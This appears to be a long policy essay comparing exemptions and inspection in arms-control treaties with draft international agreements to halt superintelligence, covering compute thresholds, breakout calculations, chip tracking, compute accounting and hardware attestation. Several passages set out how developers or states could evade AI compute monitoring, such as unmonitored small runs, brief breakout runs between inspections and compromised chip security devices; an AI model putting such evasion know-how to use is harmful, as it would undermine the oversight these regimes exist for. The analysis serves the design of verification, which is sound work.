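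On 1 December 2021 the members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia, China and Iran voted against. In the majority's view, the decision rules out another operation like the one in Moscow. It does not cover drugs delivered by dart or injection, and it created no new requirements for declarations or inspections. Because it is an interpretation adopted by vote and not an amendment, the states that opposed it can dispute whether it binds them. Still, the members narrowed an exemption without amending the treaty, which NPT members have never managed to do for enrichment.

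Police may still lawfully use tear gas, but it is easy to misuse in war. In 2024 OPCW laboratories found the riot control agent CS in samples that Ukraine had collected from its trenches. Since nearly every government may own CS, only its use on the battlefield violates the convention.

### The biological test and Biopreparat

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". "Prophylactic" covers preventive medicine such as vaccines, while "protective" covers masks, detectors and other defences. As in the chemical treaty, the test depends on purpose, type and quantity, and it extends to organisms not yet discovered or designed. But the convention has no schedules or thresholds and does not require members to declare their laboratories. A state that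 suspects a violation can consult the accused state or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto, as the Soviet Union did.

Negotiators accepted this in 1972 partly because they thought inspection could not work and partly because they thought it mattered little. President Nixon had given up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, after advisers told him that the weapons were unreliable in battle and that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent.

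The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. In 1974, two years after signing, it set up Biopreparat under the agency that ran its microbiological industry. Biopreparat made real vaccines and antibiotics, but it also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases. Its former deputy director, Ken Alibek, said it employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, officially made farm products but was equipped to produce anthrax by the tonne in wartime.

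Outsiders had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn the programme's scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Wasil and colleagues observe that the programme came to light through defectors rather than through the convention.

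British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw large fermenters and chambers built to test aerosols with explosives, which are hard to explain as vaccine work. Their hosts said that everything was for defence and refused some requests. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but they had no proof. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the offensive programme had existed, though Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspection.

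Biopreparat is probably the clearest case of a civil exemption providing cover for a weapons programme. It was officially part of the civil industry, recruited from it, and could cite civil work as an innocent explanation for its equipment. A ban that also covered civil biotechnology would not have stopped the Soviet Union, which had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, but it would have made Biopreparat's 40 sites much harder to explain.

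### The failed protocol

After the Soviet admission, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol in 1995 to add the verification measures it lacked. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some vaccine and fermentation plants. A new organisation would have made a limited number of random visits to declared sites and investigated suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the approach behind it, and the negotiations collapsed.

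One American objection was that inspections could expose commercial secrets. A drug company may spend years finding the right strain of a microbe and the best conditions for growing it, and an inspector might get that information from a swab. American firms could point to the recent experience of Pfizer, which complained about the behavior of Russian officials who toured its plants in 1994 under a separate arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States.

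Biodefence was another difficulty, because declarations would have told other governments which diseases a country was preparing for and which it was not. They might also have exposed embarrassing work. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax, both to study the threat. The United States considered the projects defensive and therefore lawful. Biopreparat's managers had made the same claim about their test chambers, and an outsider looking only at the equipment could not easily have told defensive work from offensive work.

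Export controls divided the members in much the same way as in the NPT. Iran and other developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen the controls that a group of mostly Western suppliers applies to biological equipment. They argued that members under inspection should be free to buy such equipment. The United States feared having to sell fermenters to governments it suspected of cheating.

American officials' strongest argument was that the protocol would not catch cheats. Nuclear inspectors can check a state's uranium against its records because uranium does not multiply, but a state could keep a small seed culture of bacteria, destroy everything else before a visit and grow a new stock afterwards. A few random visits a year would probably have found nothing in a well-run programme. Supporters replied that visits would still make cheating harder and riskier, since a government would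 have more statements to keep consistent, as under the nuclear Additional Protocol. American allies in Europe generally thought the draft weak but better than nothing. They may have been right, but a clean report from a weak inspectorate could also have given false reassurance.

The United States rejected the text most openly, but Russia, China and Iran had all tried to weaken parts of it.

Talks on compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention resumed only after the review conference of December 2022, which set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's mandate includes verification, scientific advice and help for poorer members, and it was due to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on new bodies for science and assistance, which are less contentious than inspection. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September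 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Daley wrote in August 2026 that the convention still had no standing verification regime.

### How much inspection explains

Inspection may not explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has a better record than the Biological Weapons Convention. States have destroyed every declared chemical stockpile under the former, which has inspectors. The latter has none, and the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat, a programme with tens of thousands of employees, during the Cold War. But each treaty has had only a few known violators, and most chemical disarmament took place after the Cold War, when the states with the largest stockpiles already wanted to get rid of them.

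States may accept inspection most readily for weapons they no longer want, so the treaty's good record may also partly reflect their lack of interest in chemical weapons. By the 1990s well-equipped armies had masks and protective suits, and gas offered them little that conventional weapons did not. Syria, which was losing ground to rebels without such equipment, found gas more useful.

Iraq allows a better comparison, because after 1991 the same UN commission searched for both chemical and biological weapons there, with powers that no treaty inspectorate has. Iraq declared a large chemical arsenal within weeks of the ceasefire, though it hid its work on the nerve agent VX. For four years it denied having made biological weapons. It passed off its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, as an animal feed factory, and inspectors visited repeatedly without being able to prove otherwise.

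Inspectors in Iraq made progress by checking quantities. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and many tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin. The case suggests that biological weapons are harder to find than chemical ones even when the inspectors, the government and the access are the same. Part of the difference may be that Iraq had used gas openly in the 1980s and could hardly deny owning it. But inspectors eventually uncovered the biological programme by applying the test in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, using import records that the convention does not require anyone to provide.

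## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence and what it permits

Like the inspections in Iraq, the most detailed proposals for an AI treaty depend on checking a quantity, in this case training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until it performs well. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference.

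The fullest of these draft proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), sets out 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

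### What the draft bans, monitors and leaves free

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned, apart from carve-outs |
| Giving a finished model more than $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training | Banned |
| Training with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than $10^{22}$ FLOP | Free |
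| Holding chips with more combined power than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |
| Holding chips equivalent to 16 H100s or fewer | Free, if the owner does not link them to other groups |
| Running existing models | Allowed, but under monitoring on larger groups of chips |

The H100 is a specialised AI chip designed by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a group of that size to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The draft sets its limit by computing power, so fewer chips would reach it if they were faster.

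In the monitored band, a developer must report each training run in advance and supply its code, its data and an estimate of its size. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must approve the run in writing. The run may use only methods from a whitelist kept by the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would manage the agreement day to day. The agency could examine the model partway through training and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

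The ban starts below the amount of training compute that leading developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues placed near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. They chose a low figure to allow for improvements in training methods, and cite the naval treaty of 1922, whose limits also forced its members to scrap existing ships. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

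With a numerical limit, inspectors don't have to judge a developer's intentions. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a company could not defend a banned training run the way India defended its 1974 nuclear explosion, by claiming a peaceful purpose.

### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 can perform about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second in the eight-bit arithmetic that developers sometimes use for training. Suppose that the owner of 16 chips keeps them working at half that speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Together they perform

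$$16 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{16}$$

operations a second. They would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in 7.3 days and $10^{24}$ in two years. With the more precise sixteen-bit arithmetic, both times would double.

An owner using only exempt chips would therefore find it hard to break the ban but not hard to break the monitoring rule. The owner would have to report a run that continued into a second week to the agency, but no inspector would be there to notice a missing report. After a year the run would have used about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, 50 times the monitoring threshold and half the banned amount. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP have so far seemed harmless and because smaller groups of chips are harder to find. They say the limit may need to fall to eight chips, the figure that *What Would it Take to Stop the Development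 of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) gave for an earlier version of the treaty.

### Running existing models

The permission to keep running existing models is probably the exemption most people would notice. A company could keep selling access to a chatbot trained before the agreement, and a hospital could keep using it. The owner of a large data centre could also keep its chips where they are, provided inspectors could verify that nobody was using them for banned training. Otherwise, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

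There is also a practical reason for this exemption. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and had released many of them openly, and no treaty could recall the copies people had downloaded. A treaty could stop people from improving those models much, so the draft limits further training to $10^{23}$ FLOP. Training that uses less than $10^{22}$ FLOP would not need permission.

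The exemption is safe only if no existing model is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. If a model could do much of AI research, a company could make rapid progress by running thousands of copies of it, without training anything. Scher said in his talk that the treaty would then have to draw the line in a different place, and that checking what people use a model for would be much harder than checking whether they are training one. Companies have released more capable models since, so negotiators could not simply adopt the 2025 judgement.

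### Who can grant a carve-out

The draft also allows carve-outs from the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Technical Body's director-general considers safe. Under a carve-out, the agency can either allow a run above $10^{24}$ FLOP under its supervision or presume approval for certain runs in the monitored band.

The director-general answers to an Executive Council that initially has only two members, the United States and China, and either can veto the agency's decisions. An American car maker that wanted to train a very large driving model would therefore need China not to object, and a Chinese hospital group would need the same from the United States. Neither government could exempt its own companies alone, but the two could agree not to veto each other's exemptions, and the draft gives no other treaty member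 a vote.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a related draft treaty online with their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same training thresholds and the same 16-chip limit, which a footnote describes as twice the level the book calls clearly safe. The two drafts differ in how they grant exemptions and how much research they restrict.

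| | The book's text | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Carve-outs | Need a two-thirds vote of the council | Granted by the Technical Body, unless a council member vetoes them |
| Runs in the monitored band | Approved if the agency does not reply or ask for more time within 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
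| Whitelist of training methods | No | Yes |
| Restricted research | Any improvement in frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency, and all AI research outside machine learning | Only work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Exemption for research on particular applications | No | Yes |

Scher and colleagues are stricter than the book about individual training runs but more lenient about research. Developers would probably prefer the book's approval rule, because an overloaded agency could not block a run by failing to answer, although it could keep asking for more time. The two-thirds vote would make exemptions slower to obtain but harder for any single government to block.

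### The compute cap of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, had few exemptions. It also set its ban at $10^{24}$ FLOP, and it covered the civilian and military "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any system above that level, with no exceptions for medicine, vehicles or any other sector. Systems between $10^{21}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would be allowed under national regulation if their developers showed that they had put suitable safeguards in place, such as outside audits.

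Miotti's text made no exception for existing models. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and MIRI describes it as the first model above $10^{25}$ FLOP. Taken literally, the treaty would have made it illegal to use a product already on sale. Members would have promised to work towards sharing the benefits of safe AI, but the text did not specify how. It also proposed an agency to study very powerful systems and learn to control them, without specifying whether the agency could build anything above the cap. The treaty resembled the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 in giving dangerous work to an international body, though it did not go as far as giving that body ownership of the world's chips.

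The 2023 draft had fewer exceptions for a developer to exploit, but it would also have turned every company and customer using a leading model against the treaty.

### Why the exemptions are there

Scher and colleagues say they tried to balance political viability against effectiveness in their terms. They considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories that make them, after which a country that left the agreement might need a decade or more to build what superintelligence requires. They rejected this because the world would lose the benefits of using the chips for permitted purposes, and because they think inspectors can keep track of the chips.

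The exemptions are also meant to attract members. Suppliers would normally sell AI chips only to countries that join, and members could make, own and use chips without fearing that other states would act against them. The draft combines the NPT's promise of civil technology with the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade penalty for non-members. Its preamble borrows from the NPT's language on peaceful benefits.

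Scher points to a weakness in the comparison with the NPT. A power station and a warhead are different products, but a more useful AI model is generally also more dangerous. The NPT could offer more and better reactors over time, whereas an agreement to halt AI could offer continued access to existing models and better specialised tools but would withhold the more powerful general models that governments and companies most want.

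The political interests are also larger. In his talk, Scher contrasted the market for CFCs, worth about $10 billion around the time governments agreed to phase out these ozone-damaging chemicals, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Annual sales and a company's value are not comparable, but he is surely right that the AI industry has far more to lose. Permission to sell existing services would protect part of the industry's value, though investors who had paid for future growth would still lose heavily.

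There is no evidence yet that these exemptions would persuade anyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They expect a better understanding of the danger to change this, which suggests that states would agree mainly out of fear. The exemptions would reduce what states give up by agreeing, as Article IV of the NPT did.

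### How quickly a fixed threshold weakens

A limit on training compute is not a fixed limit on capability, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. If efficiency rises by a factor $r$ each year, a run of size $C_0$ will match what once took a larger run of size $C_1$ after

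$$t = \frac{\ln(C_1/C_0)}{\ln r}$$

years. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, but a common outside estimate is $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 20 times the proposed ban. The table applies the formula to that gap and to two others, first at the historical rate and then at twice that rate. It assumes that progress is smooth and that nobody restricts research.

| Event | Efficiency rises 3 times a year | Efficiency rises 6 times a year |
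|---|---|---|
| A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP matches GPT-4 (a 20-fold gain) | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| An unmonitored run of $10^{22}$ FLOP matches what $10^{24}$ achieved at the start (100-fold) | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| One chip can do what 16 could at the start (16-fold) | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |

For GPT-4, the baseline for efficiency gains is the set of methods OpenAI used to train it. If those gains are counted from the model's release in March 2023, the largest permitted run would have matched it by about December 2025 at the slower rate and November 2024 at the faster one. DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a seventh of GPT-4's estimated training compute, almost exactly the saving a threefold yearly gain would produce.

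The concern is that the gains would continue past the level of GPT-4, which is not alarming in itself because people have used that model for years without disaster. A training run at the ban's threshold would eventually achieve as much as 400 runs of that size did at the start, after five and a half years at the slower rate or three years and four months at the faster one.

Members could offset efficiency gains by lowering the threshold, which Miotti's draft requires them to review at least once a year. If efficiency triples annually, cutting the threshold to a third each year would keep pace, although the largest permitted run would be up to three times as capable as intended just before each cut. If efficiency grows sixfold annually, that run would be up to six times as capable as intended, and members would have to cut the threshold roughly every five months to keep it below twice the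 intended capability.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the director-general lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the cut would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either the United States or China could therefore block any lasting reduction. Both would face pressure to do so, because each cut would outlaw training runs that companies had been allowed to make the year before.

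Even if the exemption were cut promptly, the cuts would eventually affect ordinary people. To keep the same control over capability, the 16-chip exemption would have to fall to about five chips after one year of threefold gains and to less than one chip after three years. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer computers. The agreement would have to cover good home computers after about four years, or after about two and a half years at the faster rate. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor so many machines and think it would be wrong to try.

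### Why research limits accompany the exemptions

Article VIII of the draft treaty is therefore meant to slow the gains themselves. It restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread across many unmonitored sites, and into better AI chips and ways of making them. The Technical Body would divide this work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody may carry out, fund, publish or teach.

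They also worry about sudden advances. According to an estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the operations needed to about a seventh of what they had been, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such idea could weaken the thresholds before anyone had time to revise them. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs few chips, in which case limits on chips would achieve little.

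The limits on compute would support the limits on research, since some improvements are hard to test without large training runs. But many ideas can be tried first on small models, which the exemptions allow. The two sets of limits depend on each other, and research is much harder to monitor than chips. Scher calls verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points, though he is somewhat reassured by the small number of people involved. He and his colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier models.

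The research ban also goes beyond the nuclear Additional Protocol, which only requires states to declare their fuel-cycle research. Scher concedes that American courts have never settled whether the government may classify privately developed ideas in this way. He and his colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that the alternative is worse here. Their logic is sound if their estimate of efficiency gains is roughly right, because a treaty with generous civil exemptions and no research limits would have to lower its thresholds rapidly, and the exemptions would soon disappear.

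### Could a narrow product shelter general research?

The research ban also has a civilian-use exemption. Scher and colleagues would permit and encourage research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as the research does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The distinction works well for finished products. A program that finds tumours in scans cannot write software or plan an attack, and an inspector can confirm this by testing it.

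A civilian-use exemption works less well for the methods used to build AI systems than for the systems themselves. The draft lists methods behind frontier models, including network designs, training algorithms, data preparation and ways of dividing work among chips. Few of these are specific to one application. A car company that invents a better training algorithm for its driving model may also have found a better one for language models, even if its engineers sincerely meant it only for the car.

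Some of the listed applications are also broad. "Scientific discovery" could mean a program that predicts the shape of a protein, or one that reads papers, forms hypotheses and designs experiments in any field. The second would be close to the general capability the agreement is meant to prevent. The draft restricts only research that would "materially" advance towards superintelligence or "significantly" increase capabilities, and it quantifies neither term. This invites disputes like those over the word "manufacture", which the NPT leaves undefined.

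The draft treaty's main safeguard is that an application qualifies only if the work does not advance general capabilities, even if it is labeled commercial. A division of the Technical Body would rule on doubtful cases. The whitelist of approved training methods supports this rule. A car company with permission for a large run would still have to use those methods, so it could not try out a new algorithm at scale. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code, they would have evidence of illegal research. The agency could also test the finished model for abilities that a driving system does not need.

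To detect research that never reaches a monitored site, inspectors would interview former AI researchers and place auditors in companies whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. Scher gives the example of a researcher who leaves an AI company and says his start-up is building a permitted product. He also imagines OpenAI announcing that it will give up frontier training and work only on products, with auditors inside the company to check. He describes the measures as a whole as throwing many methods at the problem in the hope that they work.

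The answer is fairly strong for large training runs. A company could hardly use a medical exemption to train a frontier language model while inspectors read its code and data, especially if the inspectors came from a rival power. The answer is much weaker for small experiments. A company with a permitted product could lawfully employ experienced researchers, own powerful chips and test new methods in runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP, which nobody checks against the whitelist. It could not use a discovery in a monitored run without revealing it, but it could keep the discovery in case the agreement ended.

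The book's text closes much of this gap by having no exemption for applications. It restricts any improvement in frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency, so it would cover the car company's algorithm whatever the company wanted it for. But it would also cover a hospital laboratory's more efficient way to train a diagnostic model, if the method also worked for frontier models. The whitelist has a milder version of this drawback, because a laboratory with a better method would have to wait for the Technical Body to approve it before using it in a monitored run. Approval would also let developers of general-purpose models use the method.

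## Permitted AI computing: hedging, breakout and inspection

A company that holds back a discovery until an agreement ends also needs chips to use it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the company keep its chips if inspectors can confirm that the chips are not training banned models. There would be many such chips. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of US GDP, and that the worldwide total will approach $1 trillion.

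### Hedging within the limits

No AI treaty is in force, so no state has yet hedged under one, but a state could do so while obeying every limit. Its companies could run large data centres for paying customers, suppliers could keep delivering new chips, laboratories could keep experienced engineers working on permitted products, and researchers could leave their best ideas unpublished. All of this makes commercial sense. A government might encourage it in order to be able to build a forbidden model later, but the state would gain that ability even if the government did nothing.

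Governments' intentions would be harder to infer than in the nuclear cases. An enrichment plant in a country with one reactor rarely makes economic sense, so other governments ask what it is for, but a data centre that sells AI services may simply be profitable. Better evidence of a hedge would be equipment that customers do not need, such as very fast links between halls of chips used only to run trained models. Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 per cent was similarly suspicious because it exceeded civilian needs.

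Dependence on foreign suppliers would also restrain a hedging state less in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor uses up its fuel in a few years, so a supplier can eventually stop it by withholding fuel. Chips keep working for years after the last delivery, so an embargo would mainly stop the state from adding more.

### The breakout sum

Suppose a government has licensed 100,000 chips of the H100's class for inference. At 2025 prices the chips alone would cost about $3 billion, less than half of 1 per cent of what the American companies are spending this year. Each chip can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and the operator keeps them working at 40 per cent of that speed. If the operator switched them all to training, the time needed for a run of $C$ operations would be

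$$t = \frac{C}{10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = \frac{C}{4 \times 10^{19}} \text{ seconds.}$$

A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, would take about 7 hours. A run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 25 times the common estimate for GPT-4, would take about 145 days.

Inspectors who visited once a month would catch the 145-day run while most of the work remained, but could miss the 7-hour run. Missing it might not matter much, since developers had already trained dozens of models above $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. The low limit is more useful for detecting larger runs early. A developer aiming for $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would cross it after 0.2 per cent of the work, and if inspectors noticed a week later, about 95 per cent would remain.

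### Where the nuclear comparison fails

These times look similar to the estimates for Iran, which in early 2023 needed about 12 days to make enough material for one bomb. Both kinds of estimate leave out other necessary work. Iran would still have had to build a device, and an AI developer would have to prepare data, set up the chips for training and recover from failed runs.

Enriched uranium retains the enrichment work already done on it, which is why a cap on Iran's stock could lengthen its breakout time. However, using a chip to answer customers' questions for a year does not reduce the work needed to train a forbidden model. An agreement on AI would therefore have to lengthen breakout time by limiting the chips or the connections between them. The closest equivalent to a uranium stock is the set of existing models, which a developer could train further instead of starting again.

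The physics that determines how much uranium a bomb needs does not change, but nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that amount falls as methods improve. A state that has made one bomb must also enrich more uranium to make another, whereas a developer can copy a finished model immediately. Daley concludes that detecting a training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

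### Breakout during a long pause

Breakout would get faster if companies could keep adding chips. If training efficiency tripled every year and the total power of the permitted chips doubled every six months, the 145-day run would shrink to 12 days after one year and about one day after two. This is a pessimistic case, because a treaty could restrict both research and chip production, but a treaty that restricted neither would be close to it.

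*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which two rival countries pause AI development, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.74 months, because its data centres would have kept growing. As the pause continues, the leader therefore has less time to respond to cheating, and both sides must spend more on monitoring to deter it.

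In Gan's example, that spending exceeds what one of the countries gains from cooperating once the response time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Verified safety research by both countries extends cooperation to 25.5 months. Neither improvement alone comes near the five-year pause in "Plan A", an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses as a test case.

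The dates depend on assumed national interests and an illustrative forecast of AI progress, so they are not predictions. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring and leaves out the secrets it might expose. The numbers are less persuasive than the general result that an exemption letting data centres grow makes the agreement harder to sustain each year, even if everyone complies.

### Finding and counting the chips

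Inspectors in Iraq could check that everything on the government's list was present, but not that the list was complete. An AI inspectorate would have to do both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification in the same way, into confirming that declared computing obeys the rules and ruling out undeclared computing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Only a few plants can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip where it is made. They could also visit data centres, count the chips already there and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. Future chips might also report their location, which verifiers would check by timing the chips' replies to servers around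 the world. This would require better protection for the secret key that identifies each chip.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a register of chip factories, chips and data centres, with representatives of each bloc on duty in the factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provides a precedent. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left.

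Aarne and Petrie's scheme relies on security devices fitted to the chips, and inspectors would test perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one. With 10,000 compromised devices, the chance would exceed 99.9 per cent. Sampling would therefore work best against the large clusters that matter most. The register would be weaker for chips sold before it began, because inspectors would depend heavily on what owners declared.

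### Accounting for the work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know how the chips have been used. In "compute accounting", the operator logs every job, and verifiers rerun a sample to check the log. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run.

Accounting works less well at larger sites. In a year, the 100,000 chips would perform about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations. A run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ would take up about 40 per cent of that total and leave an obvious gap in the log. A run of $10^{24}$ would take up only 0.08 per cent, which is probably less than the error in the accounts. Japan's Rokkasho plant would pose the same difficulty at full output. Accounting can rule out a very large run at a big inference centre, but inspectors would need other methods to enforce the ban at its stated level.

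### Telling inference from training

One approach is to measure electricity. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre in which training, unlike inference, leaves a regular rhythm in the power supply. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by a single chip, an Nvidia H200. Scher and Thiergart think such readings would be hard to rely on against a well-resourced government. They consider the method more feasible if inspectors could see the operator's code for a time, because the inspectors could then record the readings that each kind of work produces on that equipment.

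They think a physical restriction is more promising. The operator would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger flow of data that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to any code.

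One isolated group would take 226 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP by the formula above, and about 310 years to reach $5 \times 10^{26}$. The restriction resembles the "denatured" fuel of the 1946 plan because it allows the civil use but slows the forbidden one. The restriction would become less effective as researchers learned to train models over slower links, so the treaty would have to let inspectors tighten it.

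The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that monitors can currently tell them apart, but warns that the two may come to have similar patterns of computation. Daley adds that reasoning models, which compute for longer before they answer, can gain new abilities without a new training run. If most progress came from inference, much of the danger could come from exempt computing, even under a perfectly enforced training ban.

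### Hardware attestation

Engineers could also attach a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip, a design known as a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which verifiers would compare with the job the operator declared. It could also restrict which other chips the AI chip communicates with. If someone tried to open the casing, the device would disable itself.

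Rival governments would have to trust this processor. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security designs to fall short, because their makers planned for weaker attackers and rushed them to market. They suggest that rivals design a new processor together and justify each choice to one another, so that a weakness would be hard to hide. If the rivals could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different results. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the processors.

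### What is ready

The table draws on the estimates of Scher and Thiergart and of Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site and installing cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Could begin immediately, given access |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Whether employees know of a violation | Needs little preparation, but effectiveness is uncertain |
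| Slow links between groups of chips | The groups cannot easily join in a large run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Tamper-resistant processors | Each chip did the work its operator declared | One version could take under two years to design and test |
| Running sample jobs again | The operator's log is accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Network taps and power sensors | No undeclared work took place | Needs substantial research before states can rely on it |

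Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but they think determined governments could verify many agreements soon, because inspectors inside data centres can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect cheats to be able to get round the electronic methods until researchers make much more progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years with a serious effort.

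These estimates do not cover the smallest violations of the MIRI draft, because Baker and colleagues consider only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. Even two thousand chips working for two months would perform about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, four times the threshold of the proposed ban. Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal some of these violations, but a small violation involves fewer people who might talk.

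### Lessons from earlier inspectorates

Andersson Sundén and colleagues (Uppsala University, 2026) examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. In treaties with more members, inspectors came from an international institution in 47 per cent of cases. These inspectors used cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did. For an AI treaty with many members, the researchers recommend a new inspectorate that monitors computing continuously and visits sites to investigate anomalies.

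Their figures show what negotiators chose, not which methods detected cheating. But the breakout calculation supports the same design, because periodic visits cannot reliably detect a 7-hour run. They would also let an unusual reading trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would address the weakness that left challenge inspections unused under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

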